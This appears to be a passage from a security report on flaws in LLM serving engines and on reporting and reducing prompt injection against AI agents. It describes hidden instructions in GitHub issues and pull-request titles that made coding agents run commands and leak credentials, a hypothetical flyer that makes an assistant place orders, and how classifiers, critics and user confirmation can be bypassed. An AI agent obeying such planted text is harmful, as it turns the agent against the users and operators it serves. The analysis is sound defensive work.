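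CVSS scores don't reflect how many customers a flaw affects. A complete loss of service gets the same availability rating whether the server has one user or 10,000, so an operator has to consider the number of users separately when deciding how urgently to upgrade.

llama.cpp goes further than vLLM. In early 2026, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* excluded denial-of-service bugs in its server and asked people to report them as ordinary issues, which are public. This is reasonable for a program that people mostly run on their own machines. For an operator who shares a llama.cpp server among customers, it means that a request that crashes the server may become public before a fix exists.

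### Why one flaw has several scores

CVSS calculates a score from the answers to questions such as whether the attacker needs an account. The list of answers is called a vector. The same flaw can get different scores if people answer the questions differently or use different versions of the formula.

Both causes seem to affect the scores for CVE-2025-62372, the crash from wrongly shaped embeddings, which OSV scores at 6.5 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.3 under CVSS 4.0. The 4.0 vector also records a severe loss of availability in other systems, while the 3.1 vector limits the harm to vLLM. Without that extra entry, the 4.0 score would be 7.1, so the change of formula accounts for 0.6 points of the difference and the entry for 1.2. The advisory mentions only an engine crash, so the entry may refer to applications that depend on the engine.

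OSV scores CVE-2026-21869, a flaw in which a negative number makes llama.cpp write outside its memory, at 8.8, while the security company Averlon scores it at 9.8. User interaction may explain the whole gap. OSV's vector requires some action by a user, and changing that value to "none" raises the score to exactly 9.8 under CVSS 3.1. The higher score fits the description better, because the attacker only has to send requests to the server.

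When two scores differ, operators should compare the vectors and choose the values that match their deployment. For example, neither published score describes a server well if it accepts requests only from five trusted colleagues.

### Three attempts at one fix

CVE-2025-62164 shows why an operator shouldn't assume that a flaw marked "fixed" has had its cause removed. The flaw involved prompt embeddings, which let a client send a prompt as lists of numbers instead of text. The client could send these as a sparse tensor, which lists only the nonzero values and their positions. If a position lies outside the tensor's declared shape, expanding the tensor writes outside the memory reserved for it. This can crash the server and might let an attacker run code.

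PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses for tensors, can check the positions, but leaves this check off by default to save time. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) lists the flaw as affecting vLLM versions from 0.10.2 until 0.11.1. Version 0.11.1 turned prompt embeddings off by default but did not add the check, so operators who turned the feature back on were still vulnerable.

OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), a follow-up from January, describes the first fix as insufficient and lists 0.13.0 as the version that adds the missing check. The follow-up had no CVE at first, so anyone tracking flaws only by CVE number could have believed that 0.12.0 was safe. It later received one, NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*. The January record also contains a leftover field that lists the affected versions as those below 0.11.1.

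The check then failed in a different way. According to MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-73557, PyTorch stores one setting for the check for the whole process. vLLM turned the setting on before loading a tensor and restored the old value afterwards. It loaded all the prompt embeddings in a chat request at the same time, so restoring the setting after one loaded could turn off the check while another was still loading. The record lists versions from 0.20.2rc0 as affected until the fix in 0.26.0, published in August 2026, almost nine months after the first advisory.

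The scores for this series are hard to reconcile:

| Step | Score | Access the attacker needs, according to the vector | Stated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, original flaw | 8.8 (CVSS 3.1) | an ordinary account | high in every category |
| January 2026, missing check | 8.8 (CVSS 3.1) | an ordinary account | high in every category |
| The same missing check, scored by VulnCheck | 8.7 (CVSS 4.0) | an ordinary account | high in every category |
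| August 2026, bypass of the check | 6.3 (CVSS 4.0) | none | a small loss of availability |

The third row comes from *vLLM* by VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE numbers. The bypass in August lets the same kind of invalid tensor reach the same PyTorch function, so it's unclear why the possible harm is rated so much lower. The attack is harder because it depends on timing, but CVSS scores difficulty separately from harm. The requirement for an account is also doubtful. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the original route as unauthenticated, which fits vLLM's default of running without an API key. If no account is required, the first flaw would score 9.8 and fall in vLLM's critical class.

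Developers keep regression tests to catch repaired bugs that return. Such a test ideally contains the minimized input from the original report, and it must also recreate the conditions in which the bug appeared. Here, a test that sent one invalid tensor with default settings would have passed after the first fix, because the feature was off. With the feature on, the test would have failed until developers added the check. It would still have missed the bypass, which needs several tensors loading at once.

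Another vLLM flaw in GitLab's list involved the salt, a secret value that vLLM can mix into its cache entries so that one customer can't learn from the cache whether another has sent the same text. In conversations with tool calls, vLLM used the salt on the first turn but dropped it on the turns after a tool call. A regression test with a single message would not have detected the flaw.

### What advisories record and leave out

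OSV's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) is a fairly typical record. It contains:

- the CVE number and the publication date
- a short description of the flaw and its effect
- the first affected version, the fixed version and the code change that fixed it
- a severity score and its vector
- a standard category for the type of mistake, in this case a failure to validate an array index

The longer OSV record of the same flaw also includes the cause and suggested temporary protections, such as turning off media inputs. An operator who read only the CVE record would know to upgrade but not what to do until then.

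Some records give even less detail. The title of Red Hat's *Bug 2481450 (CVE-2026-9540)* (2026) gives the location of a crash only as vLLM's "OpenAI-compatible Serving Path", and the entry listed no fixed version in June 2026. That path handles most of the requests a vLLM server receives, so the title is too broad to help an operator block the attack or a tester write a regression test.

Records also rarely show how a flaw was found. In CVE-2026-73557, the discovery field is "UNKNOWN", as it was for the single-pixel crash, and the record lists no credits. Even when the field is filled in, it usually shows only whether the finder worked inside or outside the project. The CVE format allows a record to credit a tool. If reporters used that option, researchers could count how many flaws in serving engines came from fuzzing. At present, a count based on advisories would miss most of them.

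### How quickly attackers use an advisory

Published details about a flaw help attackers as well as operators. The image loader in LMDeploy, a serving engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had an SSRF flaw much like vLLM's. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw, CVE-2026-33626, has a CVSS score of 7.5 and that attacks began less than 13 hours after public disclosure.

That figure comes from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), and its starting point matters. Sysdig, a security company, had set up a vulnerable LMDeploy server as a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks. These are the times in UTC:

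| Event | Time in April 2026 | Time until the first recorded attack |
|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy publishes the advisory in its own repository | 18 April, 15:09 | 3 days, 12 hours, 26 minutes |
| NVD lists the CVE | 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours, 19 minutes |
| GitHub adds the advisory to its main database | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours, 31 minutes |
| First attack on the honeypot | 22 April, 03:35 | |

Sysdig counts from the third event because few people watch individual repositories for advisories. But a determined attacker could have started three days earlier, and someone may have attacked other servers before reaching the honeypot. The 12.5 hours therefore apply only to this honeypot and do not establish when attacks began.

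The attacker sent ten requests in about eight minutes. The attacker tried to make the server fetch cloud passwords, looked for databases and other services on the same machine, and tested whether the server could contact an outside address. They also downloaded the server's OpenAPI description and then tried an administrative endpoint that required no login by default.

Sysdig says no attack code was public at the time, but the advisory named the file and parameter and described the missing check. Sysdig adds that a language model could easily turn such an advisory into an attack. That is plausible, but nothing in the recorded session shows that this attacker used a language model.

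Leaving sample code out of an advisory would probably gain little time for operators of an open-source engine, because the fix reveals the faulty code. But operators mainly need the affected versions, the settings that expose the flaw and a temporary protection, and an advisory can give all of these without sample code. GRIEF's developers took this approach and withheld their exact triggers.

LMDeploy's fix is in version 0.12.3. Sysdig also recommends limiting which addresses a model server can contact and requiring a session token for the cloud's metadata service. An attacker who can only make the server send simple GET requests can't obtain that token. Both measures work against unreported SSRF flaws, which helps operators who can't install every patch within half a day.

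### Cyera's dispute with llama.cpp

Coordinated disclosure depends on the reporter and the developers agreeing that there is something to fix. Tokarev and Itach, who reported ten flaws in llama.cpp, describe a case in which that agreement broke down. Five of the flaws were still unpatched when they checked on 1 June 2026.

The two most serious flaws were in llama.cpp's web server, which can unload an idle model to free memory. Before handling a request, the server checks that the model is loaded, but it then releases the lock that would keep it loaded. If the server unloads the model while the handler is still reading a long request, the handler then uses the freed memory, an error known as a use-after-free. This can occur only if the operator has turned on unloading, which is off by default.

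Tokarev and Itach found these two flaws by reading the code and comparing timelines of what each thread was doing. They did not use a fuzzer, although a trace fuzzer that varied the pauses between requests might have found them. AddressSanitizer confirmed the error. In about one of every 100 attempts, they also placed their own data in the freed memory and made the server read from an address they chose. They stopped there, and write that running code would require further steps. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server*, however, states that remote attackers can execute arbitrary code, and scores the flaw at 9.2.

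The disclosure took more than a year:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Cyera reports the first flaw to llama.cpp |
| October 2025 | Cyera asks MITRE for CVE numbers |
| January 2026 | llama.cpp closes the first report without a fix |
| April 2026 | Cyera reports a flaw in the web server |
| May 2026 | llama.cpp closes that report without a fix; VulnCheck reserves ten CVE numbers |
| June 2026 | Cyera finds five flaws still unpatched, including both in the web server |
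| August 2026 | the web server flaws become public, and Cyera publishes its account |

*CVE-2026-43632* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the second web server flaw as published on 6 August. Cyera has released its own patches for the five remaining flaws. As of 12 August, Red Hat's *Bug 2512314 (CVE-2026-43631)* (2026) still listed no fixed version for the first web server flaw.

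The CVE records could also mislead an operator. VulnCheck lists b9060 as the last affected build because it was the latest at the time, but Cyera found the flaws in b9445 as well. A scanner that compares version numbers could therefore report b9445 as safe.

#### The maintainers' side

llama.cpp's policy explains some of what the maintainers expect. Volunteers run the project, and they ask for at least 90 days to prepare a fix before anyone publishes a flaw. Cyera waited much longer than that for its first report, and roughly four months for the web server. Reports must include a working demonstration, and the maintainers reject reports written entirely by AI.

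The policy is ambiguous about Cyera's main findings. It covers the web server, and memory errors that might let an attacker run code go beyond denial of service. But it advises against exposing that server to untrusted networks, and it doesn't treat problems covered by its safety advice as vulnerabilities. A maintainer could read this as excluding an attack by a stranger over the internet. Tokarev and Itach don't say why the maintainers closed the reports, so it's unclear whether this was a reason.

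An earlier llama.cpp policy lacked the lists of requirements and covered topics. On 11 January 2026, four days after the project closed Cyera's Android reports, llama.cpp's developers merged a change to narrow what they consider a vulnerability. The timing suggests that the reports may have prompted the change, but the change does not mention Cyera.

When a flaw is published without a fix, the people who package the software have no official patch to distribute. After CVE-2026-21869 appeared in January with no patch available, a developer opened Debian's *Bug#1125060* (2026), which alerted Debian's maintainers to the flaw in their llama.cpp package.

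### The number of reports

Maintainers also have to find the real flaws among many reports that lead nowhere. huntr's *vllm-project / vllm*, a page on a platform for reporting flaws in AI software, lists the outcome of each report it shows. On 1 April 2026 it had 21 reports dated that year:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | 12 |
| Duplicate | 4 |
| Spam | 2 |
| Withdrawn by the reporter | 1 |
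| Pending | 1 |
| Accepted, with a CVE | 1 |

Four of the reports concerned the endpoints outside the /v1 prefix that don't check the API key, which vLLM's security guide already described. Three more concerned one endpoint for scaling the server. One rejected report said that the API accepted infinity and "not a number" as sampling settings. A schema fuzzer could easily find this, and it may well be a bug, but a missing check is a vulnerability only if it lets an attacker do harm.

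The page covers only one reporting channel. vLLM takes its official reports through GitHub, where the share of accepted reports could be quite different. huntr no longer pays for vLLM flaws, although it paid $1,500 each for several in 2024.

huntr does not show who or what wrote these reports. Elsewhere, maintainers blame AI for a sharp rise. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes estimates from Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A popular project used to get two or three reports a week, but some now get hundreds at once, and each can take a maintainer two to eight hours. At that rate, 100 reports would take between 200 and 800 hours. A maintainer who writes the blog Adventures in Nodeland receives 20 to 40 a week, almost all written by AI. Even 20 would fill a 40-hour week at Robinson's lower figure,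 so maintainers presumably dismiss many of them faster.

The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate. He ended the project's payments for bugs and, after a month's break, began accepting reports again without paying for them. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for others, says in *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* that it now suspends for 30 days anyone who submits ten invalid reports in a row. A working group at the Open Source Security Foundation is preparing guidance and policy templates for maintainers, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

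These measures have to let good reports through, because AI tools also find real flaws. Axios reports that Aisle, a security company, used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a heavily tested encryption library. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argues that a bug an AI tool can find is hardly secret, and that private reporting only leads to more duplicates because reporters can't see each other's work. His argument makes sense for minor bugs, but when a flaw lets a stranger take over a server, the attack on LMDeploy is a good reason to keep the report private until operators can install a fix.

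A fuzzer can add to the flood of bad reports as easily as a chatbot can, since it may save thousands of failing inputs overnight. But it also produces inputs that a maintainer can run, which many of the bad reports lack. If a tester sends one minimized input per cause, checked against the current release and the project's policy, the maintainer can test the claim in minutes.

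## Reporting and reducing prompt injection

Suppose a supplier's flyer contains an instruction in small print, and a tester finds that a photo of the flyer makes a bakery's AI assistant order 500 kilos of flour in 12 of 20 trials. The tester can document this as carefully as a crash in vLLM, but it's harder to say whose bug it is or what would count as a fix.

### Why injections fit the bug process badly

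A vendor who tries the flyer once has a 40% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. Something similar may have happened when the security researcher Aonan Guan reported a prompt injection to GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how Guan hid an instruction in a GitHub issue, inside a comment that the web page doesn't display but that GitHub's Copilot agent reads. GitHub first called it a known issue that it could not reproduce, then later paid him $500.

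Even when a prompt injection works reliably, there is no faulty line of code behind it. A crash in a serving engine clearly breaks a rule, but an AI feature has a much looser specification. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes it as roughly to respond helpfully to the user, and an unhelpful reply may be something the model has always done.

The flyer might also work on other companies' models, and reporting it to one vendor doesn't alert the others. But the tester can't assume it will work on those models, since AgentVigil's prompts worked well on one model and hardly at all on another.

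It can also be unclear who should fix the flaw. The model's maker could train it to ignore instructions on flyers, and the bakery's developer could stop the assistant from ordering anything without asking. Companies' rules divide the responsibility differently. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* refers researchers to OpenAI for flaws in OpenAI's model. For a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft also refused to pay for flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely. Each party could easily tell the tester that the other is responsible. It probably helps to send two reports, one showing the model's maker that the model obeyed the flyer and one showing the developer that the order went through.

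### What four companies accept

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. Anthropic updated its public bounty policy in May. Microsoft's Copilot bounty rules, last revised in April, rely on the company's separate severity classification. Google started a dedicated reward program for AI flaws in October 2025, announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). heise online's *Google* describes which injections qualify. Google's older criteria (2023) also cover altered inputs.

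| Company | Injections it accepts | Harm the tester must show | Reproducibility | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | a third party's text that hijacks a user's agent | a harmful action or a leak of sensitive information | at least 50% of the time | not named |
| Anthropic | not named; the policy covers flaws in infrastructure and code | a vulnerability with a working demonstration | steps detailed enough to repeat | not named |
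| Google | injections that the victim can't see | a change to the victim's account or a linked product | a reliable trigger, for altered inputs (2023) | altered inputs in general (2023) |
| Microsoft | injections that affect the security of someone other than the attacker | for the top two ratings, stolen data or privileged actions | works on the latest version | an altered image is an example |

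If the assistant were the company's own product, the flyer would fare differently under each set of rules. It passes OpenAI's 50% threshold, and ordering unwanted flour is arguably a harmful action. Google might reject it because the baker could have read the small print, but would not have that objection to text that appears only after the picture shrinks. Microsoft rates an injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions for that user as Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click, so its rating would depend on how the picture arrived. Under Anthropic's policy, the tester would do best to show that the attack got past a control in the software, such as a permission check.

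#### The 50% threshold

OpenAI's threshold gives its engineers cases they can easily reproduce, but it excludes some serious attacks. If an injection works 30% of the time and the attacker can send five emails, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%, assuming the attempts are independent.

The rule also doesn't set a number of attempts. An injection with a true success rate of 40% will succeed in at least half of ten trials about 37% of the time, so a tester whose results are near the threshold should run many more than ten.

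#### Where images fit

OpenAI's wording refers to "attacker text", which plainly includes letters in a photograph but doesn't include a pattern of slightly altered pixels. A tester with an image altered in this way could report it under another of OpenAI's categories, which covers other harmful actions by an agent if the harm is plausible and material.

Microsoft lists prompt injection, such as a textual prompt from an untrusted source, separately from input perturbation, such as an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it. The flyer is presumably prompt injection and altered pixels are presumably input perturbation, but Microsoft uses the same severity scale for both, so the distinction matters little. Google's 2023 criteria accepted reports of altered inputs if an attacker could reliably make a security control misclassify something, and rejected them if there was no feasible route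 to harm.

#### Rewards

Rewards depend on the harm and sometimes on how the tester describes it. Microsoft's Copilot program lists maximum awards of $8,000 for manipulating a model's response, $12,000 for disclosing information, and $30,000 for code injection. Microsoft pays the highest single award for which a report qualifies, so a tester whose injection leaks data can qualify for a larger award by demonstrating the leak as well as the manipulated response.

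Google's top reward before bonuses is $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a payment to $30,000. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the top payout in its separate program for security flaws to $172,000, including bonuses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), good reports now earn a multiplier, partly because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker can exploit it.

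Two of the companies limit reports about problems they are already working on. Microsoft typically doesn't pay for reports of a type of flaw if it is investigating a broad fix for it. Anthropic is reworking the part of Claude Code that asks permission to run commands, and warns that it will probably close reports of ways to bypass that part as duplicates.

### Should vendors accept misbehaviour without harm?

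All four companies exclude at least some cases in which a model only produces text it shouldn't. OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks, Anthropic excludes model content, and Microsoft pays nothing for an injection that affects only the attacker.

There are good reasons for this. A user who persuades a chatbot to be rude to them harms nobody else. Engineers often can't fix a single bad reply, and OpenAI says it may consider other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have discrete fixes. Prompt injection findings also rose by 540% in 2025, according to figures from the bug bounty platform HackerOne cited by tianpan.co. A program that paid for every odd reply would soon have the same problem as the open-source maintainers who receive hundreds of weak reports.

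But there's less evidence that reports about AI are unusually poor. Google received more than 140 reports on its generative AI products in the first year of its AI bug bounty program, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led to a mitigation, similar to the rate for Google's bounty programs as a whole. This similarity may not hold for a program with no harm requirement, since Google's criteria already discouraged many of the weakest reports.

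The main argument for accepting reports that show only misbehaviour is that misbehaviour comes before the harm. The weakness that makes a model answer "pear" can cost money once a developer connects the same model to an ordering system. A researcher who studies the model alone cannot point to a victim or stolen data, even though the model's maker is best placed to remove the weakness through training.

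*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues for accepting reports of a wider range of flaws. It proposes standard AI flaw reports, disclosure programs that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. With separate bounties, a tester who finds that one picture fools four companies' models has to find four contacts and satisfy four sets of rules. A shared system would avoid this, but it would also give more people a working attack before anyone had a defence, much as vLLM's early warnings do.

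The companies already accept some of these reports through other channels, usually without promising a reward:

- Google directs concerns about content to the feedback button in each product, which records the model version and the user's context.
- Microsoft takes them through its security portal under the label "AI derived harm".
- Anthropic asks for them by email. It also pays for some jailbreaks through Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which looks for general techniques that get past its classifiers.

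This seems a reasonable compromise for single bad replies, but it works poorly for fuzzing. A tester may need to report a success rate over 500 trials, and a feedback button records only one conversation. API users may not have a button. Vendors could accept an injection report without proof of harm if the tester shows that third-party text reliably controls the model, and reserve the larger rewards for reports that demonstrate damage.

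### What a report on an image should contain

A report on an image injection needs more detail than one on text, because the picture that the model receives may differ from the file the tester sent. For the flyer, a useful report might contain:

| Item | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | the PNG itself, 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, with a checksum | a screenshot or recompressed copy has different pixels |
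| Route | attached to an email to a test account | the application may process attachments and uploads differently |
| Preprocessing | shrunk to 768 by 1,024 pixels; resizing method unknown | some hidden text appears only at one size |
| Model | exact version, date and time | the vendor may since have replaced the model |
| Settings | temperature, operator's instructions, tools and approval rules | any of these can change the result |
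| User's request | a summary of the morning's emails | it shows that the user did not ask for flour |
| Trials | 12 orders in 20 trials; none in 20 with the small print erased | the second figure shows that the instruction caused the orders |
| Action | an order for 500 kilos in a test shop, with the tool log | the model may claim to have ordered flour without doing so |

A tester who runs an open-source engine can save the preprocessed picture and attach it to the report. On a closed service, the tester can at least ask the model to read out any text in the picture, as Zhu did, and report whether the small print appears in the reply. If the injection came from a long search, the 20 trials should be new runs, not runs from the search.

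Microsoft asks for the conversation ID, which a Copilot user can get by typing a command. The ID should help engineers find the exchange even if they can't reproduce the injection. For its Microsoft 365 event, the company also asked researchers to explain how they expected the system to behave. This explanation is useful in any report, because without it a reader can't tell whether the tester objects to the order, the missing confirmation, or the fact that the model read the small print at all.

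Minimizing an image takes longer than minimizing a JSON request because the tester has to repeat the trials after each change, such as cropping the flyer, erasing the logo or shortening the instruction. Many vendors won't want this much traffic on a live service. Under Anthropic's research rules, for example, testers should avoid tools that generate substantial traffic. It is better to do a long search on a model the tester runs, or with the vendor's permission, and use the live product only for the final trials.

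### Fixes that nobody announces

Guan also attacked tools from Anthropic and Google that work inside GitHub. An instruction in the title of a proposed code change made Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review run commands and post stolen credentials in a comment. He reported this in October 2025. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised the critical flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, added a warning to the documentation and paid $100. The company may have applied a rule similar to its current policy, which sets $100 for reports that lead to a change in the documentation.

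None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE. This matters less for a chatbot that runs only on the vendor's servers, because users can't stay on an old version. But with the tools Guan targeted, developers choose which version to run and may keep it for months, and a vulnerability scanner won't warn them about a flaw with no CVE.

The Next Web partly attributes the silence to the lack of an established way to disclose flaws in AI agents. That explanation is weaker for these tools, which had version numbers and settings that an advisory could have named. The same article mentions three CVEs in another Anthropic tool, a connector for the version-control system Git, so companies can use CVEs for some AI products. Vendors would have to describe an injection risk as "reduced" more often than "fixed", but operators could still act on the advisory.

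### Remedies and what they leave open

Developers can try to stop the model from obeying the flyer, or limit what happens if it does. Google Chrome uses both approaches for its Gemini agent, which clicks and types on web pages. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the design in unusual detail but gives no attack success rates with or without each layer, so readers can't tell from it which layer contributes most to security.

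#### Training

Google trains Gemini on known attacks and uses spotlighting, which directs the model to prefer the user's and system's instructions over a page's content. Training is attractive because it protects every application that uses the model, including those whose developers didn't consider injection.

Training a model to resist injections is less effective against new wording, as PromptFuzz showed with a model that Yu and colleagues had trained this way. The experiment tested only text attacks. A model that has learned to ignore an instruction in an email might still follow the same words in a photo of a flyer unless its training included images.

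The Next Web cites a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies, which found that every coding agent tested was vulnerable and that attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. The article doesn't break this down by model or defence, so the results indicate a general risk from adaptive attackers but can't be used to estimate the risk for any particular product.

#### Classifiers

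A classifier is a separate program that looks for injections before the agent acts on them. Chrome's classifier checks every page the agent sees while the main model is working, and blocks actions based on content it classifies as an attack. Parker acknowledges it can't flag everything.

For images, the best-measured defense in the research described earlier is ScaleGuard, which compares a picture at several sizes. It stopped about three-fifths of the attacks that worked without it. It rejected none of the 70 clean pictures in the test, but a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of around 4%. At that rate, a service that handles a million pictures a day could reject 40,000 harmless ones. ScaleGuard also wouldn't detect the flyer, whose small print is present at full size, or altered pixels that never form letters.

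#### Showing users the picture the model receives

Trail of Bits recommends showing users a preview of the resized image, where they could see any instruction that resizing reveals. The preview works only against this kind of hidden text. Faint letters may be as hard to notice in the preview as in the original, and pixel noise will not be recognizable as an instruction.

Services should still keep a copy of the preprocessed picture where privacy rules allow. Even if no user looks at it in time, an engineer who later investigates the flour order can see the image the model received.

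#### Limiting what the agent can reach

Chrome's designers assume that some injections will succeed. For each task, a separate component decides which sites are relevant. The full design has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If an advertisement comes from a site on neither list, Chrome doesn't show it to the model. The first version tracked only the second list.

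The component that makes these lists doesn't read untrusted pages, so an instruction on a page can't directly make it add a site. Chrome also restricts model-written web addresses to known, public ones, because an agent could otherwise leak a password by putting it in an address. This check follows fixed rules and doesn't use a model.

Limits of this kind should work equally well against attacks in text and in images, because they don't depend on recognising the attack. They can't stop harm on a permitted site. If the baker asks the agent to order yeast, the agent needs access to the supplier's shop, which also sells the flour. A tighter limit on the tool, such as a maximum of 50 kilos per order, would prevent the worst of the harm.

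#### Checking each action

Chrome has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or rejects each action the main model proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so instructions on a hostile page can't reach it directly. If the user asked for a summary of their emails, the critic should reject an order for flour.

Harmful actions are harder for the critic to detect when they resemble the user's task. If the baker asked the assistant to restock the storeroom, an order for 500 kilos of flour might be what the baker wanted, and the critic has less context than the main model for judging the quantity. VeriGrey's technique of tying the injection to the user's task might therefore work against a critic too. This needs testing, because VeriGrey's targets had no critic.

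#### Asking the user to confirm

Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. According to Parker, the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages. This protection relies partly on models that can misjudge an action.

Asking the user to confirm is probably the best protection against the flour order, if the message gives the product, quantity and supplier. "Continue with this task?" would be nearly useless. People get used to approving requests, and some turn the requests off, as in Trail of Bits' attack on Gemini CLI. Developers should therefore require confirmation only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

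Several imperfect layers can be much better than one. In a hypothetical system where the model follows 5% of injections, the classifier misses 25% of those, and the user wrongly approves 10% of the ones it misses, one attack in 800 succeeds. The real rate would probably be higher, because this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. An attacker who can test against all of them will look for an injection that gets past both the classifier and the user.

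### From a fixed injection to a regression test

After dealing with the flyer, the developer should add the original file to the regression tests, along with the user's request, the settings and the state of the test shop. The test sends the file through the whole application and checks whether an order appears.

One clean run isn't enough to show that a prompt injection has been fixed. If the injection still worked 5% of the time, 20 runs in a row would all be clean about 36% of the time. Regression testing for rare injections therefore takes many runs, and it may be sensible to do it only before a release.

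An image test can also pass because the injected text never reached the model. If a new version of the image library shrinks pictures differently, text that depended on the old method may disappear, and an attacker could restore the attack by adjusting the file. To catch this, the test can save the preprocessed picture and check that the text is still legible. The suite should also include a harmless request, such as a genuine one from the baker to order 20 kilos of flour, because an assistant that refuses every order would pass the injection test.

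Even a valid pass applies only to the file tested. Developers who repair a missing length check in C++ code can often show that the program now rejects all overlong input. Training a model on the flyer gives no such guarantee, and the same instruction may still work in another language, in larger letters or on an invoice. A pass is weaker evidence if the developer used the flyer for training or to tune a classifier, because the system may have learned to recognise that picture.

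A better test set includes variants that the team making the fix has not seen. A fuzzer could rewrite the small print in 50 ways and vary its size and position, and the team could use half of the results for the fix and keep the rest for testing. Google uses a related method for Chrome, in which an automated system starts with attacks written by security researchers, expands them with language models and runs them on isolated malicious sites. Engineers then check the attack success rate after each change to see whether a defence has become worse.

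People outside the company can supply attacks that its fuzzer wouldn't generate. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that an invitation-only event in Tokyo for finding AI flaws produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents* (Nusca, 2026) describes a contest with $300,000 on offer for fooling an agent. The company can use outsiders' successful attacks as new seeds, though each will need the same repeated trials as the flyer.

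Controls outside the model are easier to test. If the ordering software refuses any order above 50 kilos without the baker's approval, the developer can submit an unapproved order for 51 kilos directly to the software, which should refuse it every time. That test covers the flyer and every rewritten version of it, as long as the assistant has no other way to place an order.
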